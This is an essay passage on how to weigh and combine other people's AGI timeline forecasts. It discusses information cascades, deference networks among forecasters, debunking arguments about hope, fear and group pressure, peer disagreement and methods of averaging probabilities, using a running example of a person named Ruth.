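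Under these rules, a cascade settles on the wrong answer one time in ten. The first two people are both right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16, and if they disagree, the process starts over with the next two. Adding more people doesn't reduce the chance of error, whereas a majority of a hundred people who each relied on their own evidence would almost never be wrong.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also used cascades to explain why mass behaviour can be fragile. If Carl had described his evidence instead of only giving his answer, Dana would have counted two pieces for yes and one for no. If her own evidence had also pointed to no, the count would have been two to two and she would have said no, ending the cascade.

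Stating probabilities helps for the same reason. Ana would have said 75%, Ben 90% and Carl 75%, and the drop after Ben would have shown that Carl's evidence pointed the other way. This works only if listeners know who had already heard whom. Ruth's friends gave her a date without a probability, so she can't tell whether one of them had doubts that the others' evidence outweighed.

### Whether a follower's opinion adds anything

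The 43% figure depends on the assumption that someone who repeats an opinion adds no support to it, and philosophers disagree about that. Thomas Kelly argues that the number of people who hold a view means little unless they reached it independently. Goldman's guru example supports this most clearly, because the followers would have believed whatever the guru said.

Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on others are often more careful than that. A student may accept her teacher's view only after considering how reliable he is and whether the view fits what she already knows. She depends on him, but she would have rejected the view if it had seemed wrong, so her acceptance is some evidence for it.

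Suppose Ruth's friend Priya got her date from Omar. If Priya would have repeated anything he said, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she would instead accept his prediction 90% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.8, and her agreement raises Ruth's estimate from the 43% she reached with Omar alone to 57%. Lackey is therefore right that a follower can add weight, though Priya adds less than an independent friend, who would have raised the estimate to 69%.

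Zach Barnett asks whether an observer should have expected the agreement in advance. If two people were certain to reach the same conclusion, he argues, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone, even if they have never spoken. For example, two strangers who extend METR's trend to the same target with the same doubling time will get the same date.

Barnett's test is harder to use when agreement was likely but not certain. If Priya agrees with Omar nine times out of ten, she may be accepting his predictions without checking them, or she may check his work carefully and usually find it sound. Ruth could ask her to name one of Omar's predictions that she rejected and explain why.

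### Whom people defer to on AI timelines

The organiser of a 2022 survey suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when nearly everyone's knowledge came from the same ten or so people. That October, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss risks from AI, named the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

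The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, and the respondents themselves. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, were the next most common. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, so they also counted those three as one group. Someone who consulted all three would have had fewer than three separate opinions.

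Copying a date also means copying the errors behind it. Everyone who adopted the date Cotra gave in 2020 was relying on her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, even if they had never heard of that estimate, and it turned out to be far too low.

The survey is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Anyone could take part, 91 people is a small sample, and respondents didn't say how much weight they gave each name. It is also four years old. The organiser suspected more deference than the answers showed, because some of the less famous people respondents named probably deferred to the famous ones.

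The answer "myself" may be the least reliable. One reader pointed out that people like to think they have a view of their own, even when the survey is anonymous. A respondent who thought they had probably given that answer later described their "inside view" as a mixture of confusion, objections to other people's methods and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They were still influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, although they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

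### Cotra's own deference

By early 2025, Cotra was deferring to other people, as she said in a LessWrong comment on a late 2023 discussion in which she, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil had compared their timelines. She posted the comment after OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and by 7 January 2025, when other comments linked to it.

Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. They understood the arguments she thought most important about as well as she did, and they had much more practical experience with the best AI systems, which she didn't regularly use in her work. She trusted employees of AI companies less, even though they had more experience still, because she found them less rigorous about the arguments and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025.

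She also had her own evidence. She had paid for new tests of AI agents and expected the best systems to master them in two to three years, but they were on course to do so in one to one and a half years. In another comment, she put her median one to two years later than Greenblatt's, so she hadn't simply copied his.

Cotra was replying to Greenblatt, who had described his dates as about halfway between Kokotajlo's and the ones she gave in 2023. If Ruth had consulted all three that January, she would have heard some of the same judgements more than once. Deferring to people with more experience may well have made Cotra's forecast more accurate, but it also made the forecast less useful to someone who had already heard theirs.

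Such links are easy to miss. In an online discussion of very short timelines, one participant advised watching how people with good track records were changing their minds. He cited Cotra's comment as an example and added that Greenblatt had made similar changes. Another participant then quoted Cotra's statement that she was deferring to Greenblatt.

The links have become closer since then. Cotra now works at METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she used its time horizons to judge her forecasts for 2026. When Redwood Research published Greenblatt's analysis of Anthropic's prediction, he thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. People can comment on a draft without agreeing with it, and good criticism improves a forecast. Still, Ruth shouldn't treat the errors in these people's forecasts as independent.

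### Whether different methods are independent

Agreement between methods might be more convincing than agreement between people. In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but add that all the methods have significant limitations.

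They are right that the methods can fail in different ways. A badly worded survey question can't affect a computing-power model, so it can't explain why the forecasts from both changed.

But the people who use these methods read one another's work and watch the same AI systems improve. Anyone who had known in 2021 how quickly language models would improve could have predicted that all three methods would give earlier dates. By Barnett's test, the shift is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. It is still important evidence, because faster-than-expected progress is a good reason to expect AGI sooner. The agreement is less useful for deciding whether progress on tests will lead to AGI at all, because forecasters who use different methods may all assume that it will.

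The methods also agree only on the direction in which their forecasts moved. Between two rounds of the same survey, the median date for machine intelligence moved by 13 years and the date for full automation of labor by 48. If the forecasts from three methods each moved earlier or later at random, all three would move in the same direction one time in four.

Some of the report's recommendations count against its use of the word "independent". Sarma and colleagues write that AI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and they want economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge its shared assumptions. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. If the field needs these changes, its methods are less separate than the claim about a stronger signal requires.

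Ruth shouldn't count the RAND report as a further opinion on the date either, because it is a useful survey of other people's forecasts but offers no date of its own. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, drawing partly on their training data, which probably included many of the forecasts under review. The human researchers checked every citation and found that the drafts sometimes exaggerated how confident a source was, but they saw no sign that errors pushed the analysis in one direction. They thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such forecasts are much less reliable.

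### Keeping opinions separate

Forecasters can make their opinions easier to count by giving two figures. The first is their independent impression, which is what they would believe from the arguments and data alone. The second is their all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's opinions into account.

People who share only their all-things-considered views can talk each other into near certainty. Suppose Omar and Lena both start at 50% and each has separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. On Monday each tells the other "75%", and both correctly move to 90%. On Tuesday they compare figures again. If each treats the other's 90% as new evidence, their odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, or almost 99%, although neither has learned anything since Monday. They could avoid this by combining only their independent impressions and using their all-things-considered views to make decisions.

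Cotra's comment shows how useful the distinction is. She had expected AI assistants that could book her flights by then, and she couldn't tell whether their absence meant that impressive test results would carry over poorly to real work. Her own intuitions were closer to a more sceptical commenter's, but she was largely deferring to the consensus in her social circle that the problem didn't matter much. If she had reported only her conclusion, a reader would have counted her as another person who had considered the problem and dismissed it.

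Giving two figures has drawbacks. Newspapers have already confused a most likely year with a model's output, and given two probabilities they might quote the wrong one. Forecasters deliberately leave good evidence out of an independent impression, so they may be embarrassed to publish it. Many people can't separate the two figures anyway, as the survey respondent found.

It is easier to say where a view came from. The survey's organiser suggested that people could, for example, say they had simply adopted Cotra's dates because she seemed to have thought about the question more than anyone else. Saying so makes the speaker sound less impressive, and sometimes the source is confidential, but it helps the listener avoid counting the same opinion twice.

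If people don't volunteer their sources, Ruth can trace them. Suppose Omar and Lena are two of her five friends, and she asks all five where they got their dates:

| Friend | Where the date came from |
|---|---|
| Omar | METR's time horizons |
| Priya | Omar |
| Tom | Kokotajlo's forecasts, which use METR's time horizons |
| Lena | Colleagues at her AI company |
| Nadia | Unreleased models at the same company |

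The five opinions come mainly from two sources, METR's measurements and what people have seen at one company. If each source has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the two are independent, together they would raise Ruth's probability to 69%. But METR tests models from companies like Lena's, so both sources may be wrong for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5, they would raise her probability only to 52%. Priya and Tom might add a little if they checked what they were told.

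Tracing a date to its source takes time, and people forget where they first heard it. Tracing can also make Ruth too dismissive. If all five friends had relied on one excellent set of measurements, they would still have a good reason for their date, even though she should count those measurements only once.

### The case for forming a view of one's own

None of these remedies works if nobody has an independent impression to report. In 2026, a writer on LessWrong described having half-seriously considered rolling a die to choose which forecaster to believe. Every forecaster on the list was cleverer and better informed, so the writer had seemed unlikely to improve on any of them.

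The writer came to reject this reasoning, but not because they thought they could outguess the experts. One objection was that deferring still requires judgement. A person choosing between a forecasting site and the heads of AI companies has to decide whether to give more weight to past accuracy or inside information, and that takes some understanding of the subject. Another was that a person who has only copied a date can't tell what a new development means for it and has to wait for the source to change it.

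The writer also pointed out that surveys and prediction markets are only as good as their participants are independent. Ruth might get the most accurate date by deferring to a good forecaster, but if everyone deferred to him, the average of a thousand opinions would contain no more information than his alone. Avoiding this requires people to work out their own views, which takes time and may leave them with worse views than the ones they could have borrowed.

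The writer accepted that reasoning from scratch often goes badly wrong, and nobody expects Ruth to learn machine learning and build her own model. She could start with how close AI is to doing the research in her own field. That is the part of the question she is best placed to judge, and her friends may know very little about that research. She could give the best available AI systems some problems from her field and write down her conclusions before asking the five what they think.

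## Checking whether hope, fear or group pressure set the date

When Ruth compares her conclusions with her friends' date, she may notice that she wanted to agree with them. She likes them, and expecting AGI by 2030 is part of belonging to their circle. Some critics think most people who expect AGI soon are in this position, and that their dates are closer to faith than to forecasting.

### AGI as a conspiracy theory or a religion

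In the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) argues that belief in AGI has much in common with conspiracy thinking. A conspiracy theory needs a story flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. Heaven finds nearly all of this in talk about AGI. He adds that the comparison isn't exact and that he isn't dismissing the field's results.

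His main evidence about dates is the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025. They moved their dates for AGI later rather than concluding that it was unattainable, or at least that language models wouldn't lead to it. The article also quotes Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles and once studied a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong.

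Unlike the Arizona group, which kept its belief unchanged, the AGI enthusiasts at least moved theirs toward the evidence. A disappointing model is evidence of slower progress, but much weaker evidence that AGI is impossible. Kokotajlo also pushed his dates back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026. Heaven's criticism is fairer when aimed at people who never gave a probability, because they can treat every delay as unimportant.

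Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the philosopher Émile Torres regards a group of movements around AI, including effective altruism and transhumanism, as a "secular religion". Torres points to promises of immortality, a paradise without suffering, and resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, replies that this account is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects that Torres groups together people who expect very different things. Brennan says the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone.

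Torres expects any attempt to carry out the believers' project to end in human extinction, and doesn't consider it a harmless fantasy. Someone could therefore accept that the AGI movement is a religion and still think AGI by 2030 is likely.

Scholars of religion also compare AI to religion without meaning to debunk anything. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, claims that AI has already become a religion because of how people talk about it and treat it, not because they worship machines. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Suzanne van Geuns calls the label "not a gotcha but a guidepost" to where people have placed their hopes for a better future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the more practical complaint that AGI is a vague goal which shapes people's expectations well beyond what is technically feasible.

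### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle its truth

Some writers go further and treat the resemblance as a reason to worry less. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot argues that the predicted AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, so the warnings matter more as an expression of old anxieties than for policy. This is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. People have also described nuclear war in the language of the Book of Revelation, but that doesn't make nuclear weapons less dangerous.

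A better argument, close to Thelot's, is that many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong so far, so we should give such a prediction a low probability if we know nothing else about it. But this depends on the choice of reference class, and Omar's forecast belongs to two: predictions of enormous change and extensions of a measured trend in technology. Critics still have to address his measurements, even if his hopes resemble a preacher's.

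The philosopher Roger White separates the grounds for a belief from its other causes. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of a man who believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. That memory explains his belief and also gives him a reason for it. "You only think that because your friends do" also explains a belief, but whether the friends' opinion is a reason to hold it depends on how they formed their view.

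According to debunking arguments, a belief loses support if its cause has no connection with the facts. Suppose Lena predicts AGI by 2030, and Ruth learns that Lena would have said this whether or not AGI was coming by then. Lena's prediction is then no evidence, so Ruth should go back to the credence she had before she heard it. She shouldn't go any lower, because a worthless prediction isn't evidence against the date.

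### If Ruth had joined another group

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

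Vavova calls such a cause an irrelevant influence, meaning one that affected a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether it is true. Everyone's beliefs have causes like this, so they can't all be grounds for giving a belief up. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought someone with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that her upbringing had led her to them. Vavova replies that learning about an influence can be evidence of error. Someone who discovers that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

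Suppose Ruth met her five friends because she rented the cheaper of two rooms. In the other house she would have met five people who think AGI is fifty years away, and she would now say 5% instead of 80%. The rent is irrelevant to when AGI will arrive, but how much its influence on her estimate should worry her depends on what she would have learned in each house.

If Ruth's friends showed her measurements that the other group had never seen, she found evidence by taking the cheap room, and she can count that as luck, as Dworkin suggests. But if both groups knew the same measurements and only read them differently, she is in Cohen's position. Living in the first house would have convinced her whether or not AGI was coming by 2030, so her feeling convinced is no evidence that it is. She should set that feeling aside and go back to the arguments. If she had lived in the other house, she would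 have to do the same with her 5% estimate.

According to Vavova, White thinks that such cases are worrying only because of something else, such as disagreement. On his view, Ruth should be bothered that informed people give much later dates, not that she might have been one of them. The hypnosis case suggests Vavova is right to treat the two worries as separate, because the victim should doubt her belief even if nobody disagrees with her.

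Another reply is that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. Omar may trust trends more than Ruth's sceptical colleague does without either being mistaken. Vavova points out that people can still break their own standards through bias, poor memory or wishful thinking. If Omar usually distrusts a trend until it has held for twenty years, he should be able to explain why he made an exception for METR's trend.

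Learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief may also leave a person worried without giving her enough reason to drop it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that the worry still gives her a reason to investigate. Ruth's is probably a gray case. She can't rerun her life in the other house, but she can ask people like those who live there what evidence they have.

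### Selection of believers

People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on AI or forecast its progress, so experts could be unusually convinced even before anyone in the field influenced them. Suppose 1,000 students study the question and 100 conclude that AGI is near. Thirty of those 100 take jobs in the field, but only 9 of the other 900 do. Then 30 of the 39 people in the field (77%) think AGI is near, compared with 10% of all the students. This can happen even if everyone is honest and nobody copies anyone else.

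Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, makes the same point with the example of someone who chooses his advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet. Their agreement about the diet should count for much less, even if each reached that view independently, because his way of choosing them guaranteed that they would agree.

There is some evidence that the AI field has selected for people who believe in AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that people needed vision and stubbornness to work on it. But he says AI is now the sort of career a grandmother recommends, so this selection may be weaker among newer researchers.

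The surveys fit this explanation too. AI Impacts selects respondents by what they have published, regardless of their views on AGI, and their latest median for high-level machine intelligence is 2042. Among people who chose to forecast AI's 2025 test scores, half expected it by 2030. But the second group may have followed AI more closely, so we can't tell whether knowledge or selection explains the difference. Selection also doesn't show that the believers are wrong. The researchers whose colleagues rolled their eyes at them in 2010 expected more from AI than most of the field did, and progress since then has been closer to their expectations.

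### Anxiety and hope

In one online discussion of timelines, a participant suggested that fear spreads through a group and reinforces itself. Someone who thinks AGI might come in two years and kill everyone finds it hard to stay calm. Others pick up the fear and become hard to talk to about later dates. The participant based this on personal experience of such conversations and offered no measurements.

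Brennan told Religion News Service that they regularly go to parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, which makes the fear easy to believe. But frightened people may predict early dates because fear changed their judgement, or they may be frightened because they already expected AGI soon. To tell which came first, researchers would have to record people's predicted dates and moods before they joined such a group and again afterwards.

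Fear also can't fully explain the early dates, because some of the people who give them expect a paradise. Hope could bias their forecasts in the same direction, since people who long to see AGI want it to arrive in their lifetimes. One commentator used to think that this hope made most forecasts too early, but later decided that bias had made them too late.

### Whether social pressure fixed Cotra's date

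That commentator changed his mind because of one critic's argument about Cotra's *Biological Anchors*. The critic suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the report's date before she chose its inputs. In the critic's view, if she had entered a faster rate of progress in algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The critic was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

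The critic cited the fact that Cotra later moved her date earlier, in the same direction as opinion around her. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events in the world. She gave about five reasons for it, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. The critic concluded from this that a reasonable version of the original model could have produced an earlier date.

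Scott Alexander had taken the suggestion seriously, but became less convinced when he looked more closely at the report. Cotra had used the only existing study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom over that input, and most of her other inputs were about right. She rounded the study's rate down, but he thought the date would have been far too late even if she had rounded it up.

A rough calculation supports part of his reply. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, using the study's own rate instead of her lower one moves the date from 2042 to 2038, while the corrected inputs give 2032. Social pressure on her rounding could therefore explain at most four of the ten years, and most of the remaining error comes from the study. Pressure may still have affected her other choices. The critic admitted that this suggestion is very hard to disprove, which is a reason to give it little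 weight without further evidence.

### The same scrutiny for late dates

Pressures on forecasters can also favour late dates or silence. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that AGI used to be a dirty word, and another prominent researcher said he had thought the idea loony. A young scientist who expected AGI soon would have had good reasons to keep quiet. People may also dismiss early dates because they have trained for decades in work that AGI would replace, or because the idea frightens them. When the magazine's Will Douglas Heaven suggested to the AI researcher David Krueger that AGI was an article of faith, Krueger said this was backwards and that it takes faith to believe AGI won't happen.

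In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) compares talk about AGI to prophecies of the end times and says the excitement makes him suspicious. He then puts the chance of AGI, meaning a single system that exceeds people's cognitive abilities in all areas, at approximately zero for 2027, 2030 or 2041. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey, taken together, put the chance of a comparable milestone by 2041 at nearly 50%.

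Lindsay's suspicion can't support a figure that low, because showing that companies exaggerate only gives us a reason to discount what they say. He also argues that computers don't care about anything and can't make real commitments to a social world. That matters if AGI requires that kind of caring, but he doesn't show that a machine must care about proteins or contracts to work on them better than people do. He acknowledges that he can't do justice to such questions in a short article. He also grants that AI will beat people at many specific tasks, but says machines have always done so, so it's hard to see what result before 2041 would change his mind. His dismissal therefore has the same weakness as Lena's 90%.

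Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting someone's word by attributing a bias to them. He asks how often this lets a person rationally keep her view when others disagree. Debunking won't help Ruth much if her friends can say her colleague is in denial as easily as the colleague can say they are in a cult.

Hearing opposing views can even make matters worse. Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members don't hear other views, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders in advance. Ruth can get Omar out of a bubble by introducing him to a well-informed sceptic, but if he is in an echo chamber, the meeting may only confirm what his friends told him about sceptics. Words like "cult" and "denial" can teach people this distrust.

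### Signs that a wish is holding the date in place

Ruth can look for motivated belief without guessing what anyone wants. One sign is a forecast that doesn't change when an argument for it fails. Suppose Tom gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2030 because of METR's trend. Ruth shows him that the trend is unreliable above 16 hours, and he cites company revenue instead and stays at 70%. He may have several good arguments, so she should ask him beforehand how much each one contributes. If he says he would be at 50% without the trend, he ought to move towards 50% when he stops trusting it.

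Another sign is treating good and bad news unequally. Suppose Nadia gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and thinks a new model is as likely to impress her as to disappoint her. If an impressive model would raise her estimate to 70%, a disappointing one should lower it to 50%, because the two must average to her current 60%. If she stays at 60% after a disappointment and says the company is hiding its best work, her estimate can only rise. A sceptic makes the same mistake if he counts each failed test against AGI but calls each success a trick. Ruth can check for this by asking Nadia for both figures before the model comes out.

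Another bad sign is that nobody in a group can name a finding that would change the date. How the group treats a member who changes her mind also matters. The others may learn something by discussing her reasons, but if they stop inviting her, everyone who remains has an incentive to keep agreeing.

These signs show that a person's word deserves less weight, but they don't show that the date is wrong. If Ruth finds out that Omar badly wants AGI to arrive, METR's measurements are still as good as they were before.

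Ruth should look for the same signs in herself. If she is dreading the doctorate, believing that AGI will arrive by 2030 gives her a respectable reason to turn it down. She could ask herself how much evidence she would need to believe that AGI is at least twenty years away, and whether she asked for as much before believing her friends.

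## Combining conflicting judgements and stating the result

After Ruth has examined her friends' reasons and her own, she still has to decide how to weigh the views of equally informed people who give much later dates. The AI Futures Project's dates, which begin in 2027, are among the earliest. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives a median AGI date of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, has given 2045 for the automation of all remote work. In late July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were in between, forecasting the "first general AI system" for October 2032.

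| Who | Date | What has to happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | AI can replace all of a company's human researchers | Nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% before 2028 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | As above |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | AI can fully automate AI research | None stated |
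| Metaculus | October 2032 | AI passes a set of tests, including one in robotics | None |
| Ord | 2038 | AI could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the pace of science | None |
| Erdil | 2045 | AI automates all remote work | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | 2047 | AI outperforms skilled professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
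| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050 | As above | As above |

Some of these dates depend on conditions, and the forecasts would be later without them. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date is 2050 if they do agree. If one person held both views, her chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, and it wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The AI Futures dates leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 an 80% chance without a slowdown and a 40% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her overall chance of AGI by 2030 is then 68%.

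### Definitions and facts

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions of the AI being predicted. AI that replaces the researchers at an AI company doesn't have to be good at tax law. Mowshowitz expects it to lead quickly to AI that is good at other work too, because it could be used to build better AI. Someone who doubts this could accept both dates without contradiction.

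But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had in mind. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree about dates. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, although their distributions overlapped a lot.

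One of these factual disagreements should be testable soon. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks on METR's test, with 80% success, by 2030. Claude Opus 4.6 managed about one hour in February 2026, so AI needs three more doublings to reach eight. That would happen by about the end of October 2026 at the faster of METR's two rates, or by September 2027 at the slower one. If AI has reached eight hours by then, the experts underestimated how fast test scores would rise. They could still be right about 2050 if test scores are a poor guide to how close AGI is.

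### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers have written a lot about what a person should do when she disagrees with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed as she is and as good at reasoning. David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and been right equally often, but this time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in her own answer and take the other's as seriously as her own.

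Adam Elga defends the same view by asking what would happen if she favoured her own answer. Suppose she always thinks it 70% likely that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will conclude that she was right in about 70 and that she must be better at arithmetic than her friend. But she has never checked a bill, so she has no evidence for this. Elga concludes that she should give her friend's answer the weight she would have given it before either of them calculated.

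Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose two people share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, even though the first was right. Kelly originally thought the first person could stay at 20%. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but he still thinks it must be weighed with the original evidence, so the person who read that evidence correctly should move less.

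The trouble with Kelly's advice is that each person believes she is the one who read the evidence correctly. Christensen therefore requires anyone who discounts the other person to have a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning. If the friend had said her share was $450, more than the whole bill, that would be such a reason. Ruth has a reason of this kind for discounting Lena, because Lena couldn't name anything that would change her mind.

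Elga's rule is also less demanding than it sounds. He points out that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions, so neither thought the other equally reliable to begin with. Omar and a sceptic may disagree about whether trends last, whether test scores matter and how companies adopt new tools. Each can then say the other was never a peer. This makes it too easy for a person to dismiss others and listen only to those who agree with him.

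Ruth's situation is different because she hasn't worked out a date in enough detail to defend it against specialists. Kelly's advice to keep the better reading of the evidence doesn't help her if she can't tell which reading is better. She can start by giving equal weight to people with similar track records and knowledge, as Elga would, and give one of them less weight when she can see that their argument fails.

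### What lasting disagreement shows about the evidence

Well-informed people who have studied the evidence still disagree about when AGI will arrive, which suggests that the evidence doesn't settle the date. They do respond to evidence, though. Ord notes that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant AGI in 10 to 20 years, which is now what many people with long timelines expect. Both sides have therefore shortened their timelines. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five groups of experts, found none of them especially reliable, and concluded that they neither rule in nor rule out AGI in the near future.

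Individual forecasters also change their estimates a lot. Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. A year later, he and his co-authors thought such AI might well arrive before 2028. When a careful forecaster's estimate moves that far in under two years, the evidence he had at each point probably didn't justify a narrow range of dates.

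Some of the disagreement may persist because people haven't seen the same evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes reactions to METR's redacted report on Anthropic. A critic of predictions of runaway progress wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is very alarmed by METR's findings, agreed that the debate needs much more concrete evidence. If Anthropic published what it removed, the two sides might disagree less.

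Experts would still be uncertain even if they settled all their differences. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated the variance in experts' AI forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Across all questions, each source accounted for about half of the variance. If the disagreement disappeared but the experts stayed as unsure as they are now, the variance would halve, and a range 20 years wide would shrink only to about 14 years.

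Disagreement counts against anyone who is nearly certain, but it doesn't make every date equally reasonable. Some people may be reasoning badly, and Ruth should give them less weight when she can show that they are.

### Averaging 60%, 25% and 8%

Suppose Ruth sends the prediction she wrote down earlier to three people outside her circle, so that they all estimate the same thing. An AI engineer gives it a 60% chance of coming true by the end of 2030, a professional forecaster gives 25%, and an economist gives 8%. She has no reason to trust one more than another.

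She could take the simple average:

(60% + 25% + 8%) / 3 = 31%

Or she could average the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. This is the same as multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root. The odds are 1.5, 0.333 and 0.087 to 1. Their product is 0.0435, and its cube root is 0.35. Odds of 0.35 to 1 are a probability of 26%.

The simple average makes sense if Ruth thinks one of the three has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if she thinks all three are estimating the strength of the same evidence, each with an error that could go either way. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is about as large a change as going from 50% to 9%.

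The choice matters most when somebody is very confident. If the economist had said 0.1% instead of 8%, the simple average would have fallen only from 31% to 28%, but the average of the log-odds would have fallen from 26% to 7%. If he had said 0%, averaging the log-odds would have given 0% whatever the others thought. That method would give Jon Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at approximately zero, nearly a veto. Ruth should let one person affect the result that much only if he has shown that his very low probabilities are accurate.

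The methods also handle new evidence differently. Suppose AI does something that triples everyone's odds, so the three people now say 82%, 50% and 21%. If Ruth averages log-odds, she gets 51% whether she combines the new figures or triples the odds of her old 26%. If she uses simple averaging, the new figures give 51%, but tripling the odds of her old 31% gives 57%. These last two answers differ because the engineer found the evidence less surprising than the economist did, so Ruth should now trust him a little more. If she adjusts the weights for that, averaging the new figures also gives 57%.

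Both methods assume that the three people mostly share their evidence. Suppose instead that all three started at 20%, as Ruth did, and then each learned something the others don't know. The engineer's move to 60% implies a likelihood ratio of 6, the forecaster's 25% implies 1.3, and the economist's 8% implies 0.35. Ruth should then multiply her starting odds by all three ratios, which gives 41%, higher than either average.

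These three have all read METR's measurements, so an average is more suitable. Most of Ruth's friends relied on the same measurements, directly or indirectly, so she shouldn't add their opinions. Her result is lower than the 52% she got when she treated the friends' two sources as correlated, because she has now consulted people who know those measurements and still expect AGI later.

### Errors that everyone shares

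No way of averaging can correct a mistake that everyone has made. If the engineer, the forecaster and the economist all assumed too slow a trend, and their odds should have been three times as high, the right answer would have been about 51%. Ruth could not have detected this error from the 31% or the 26%.

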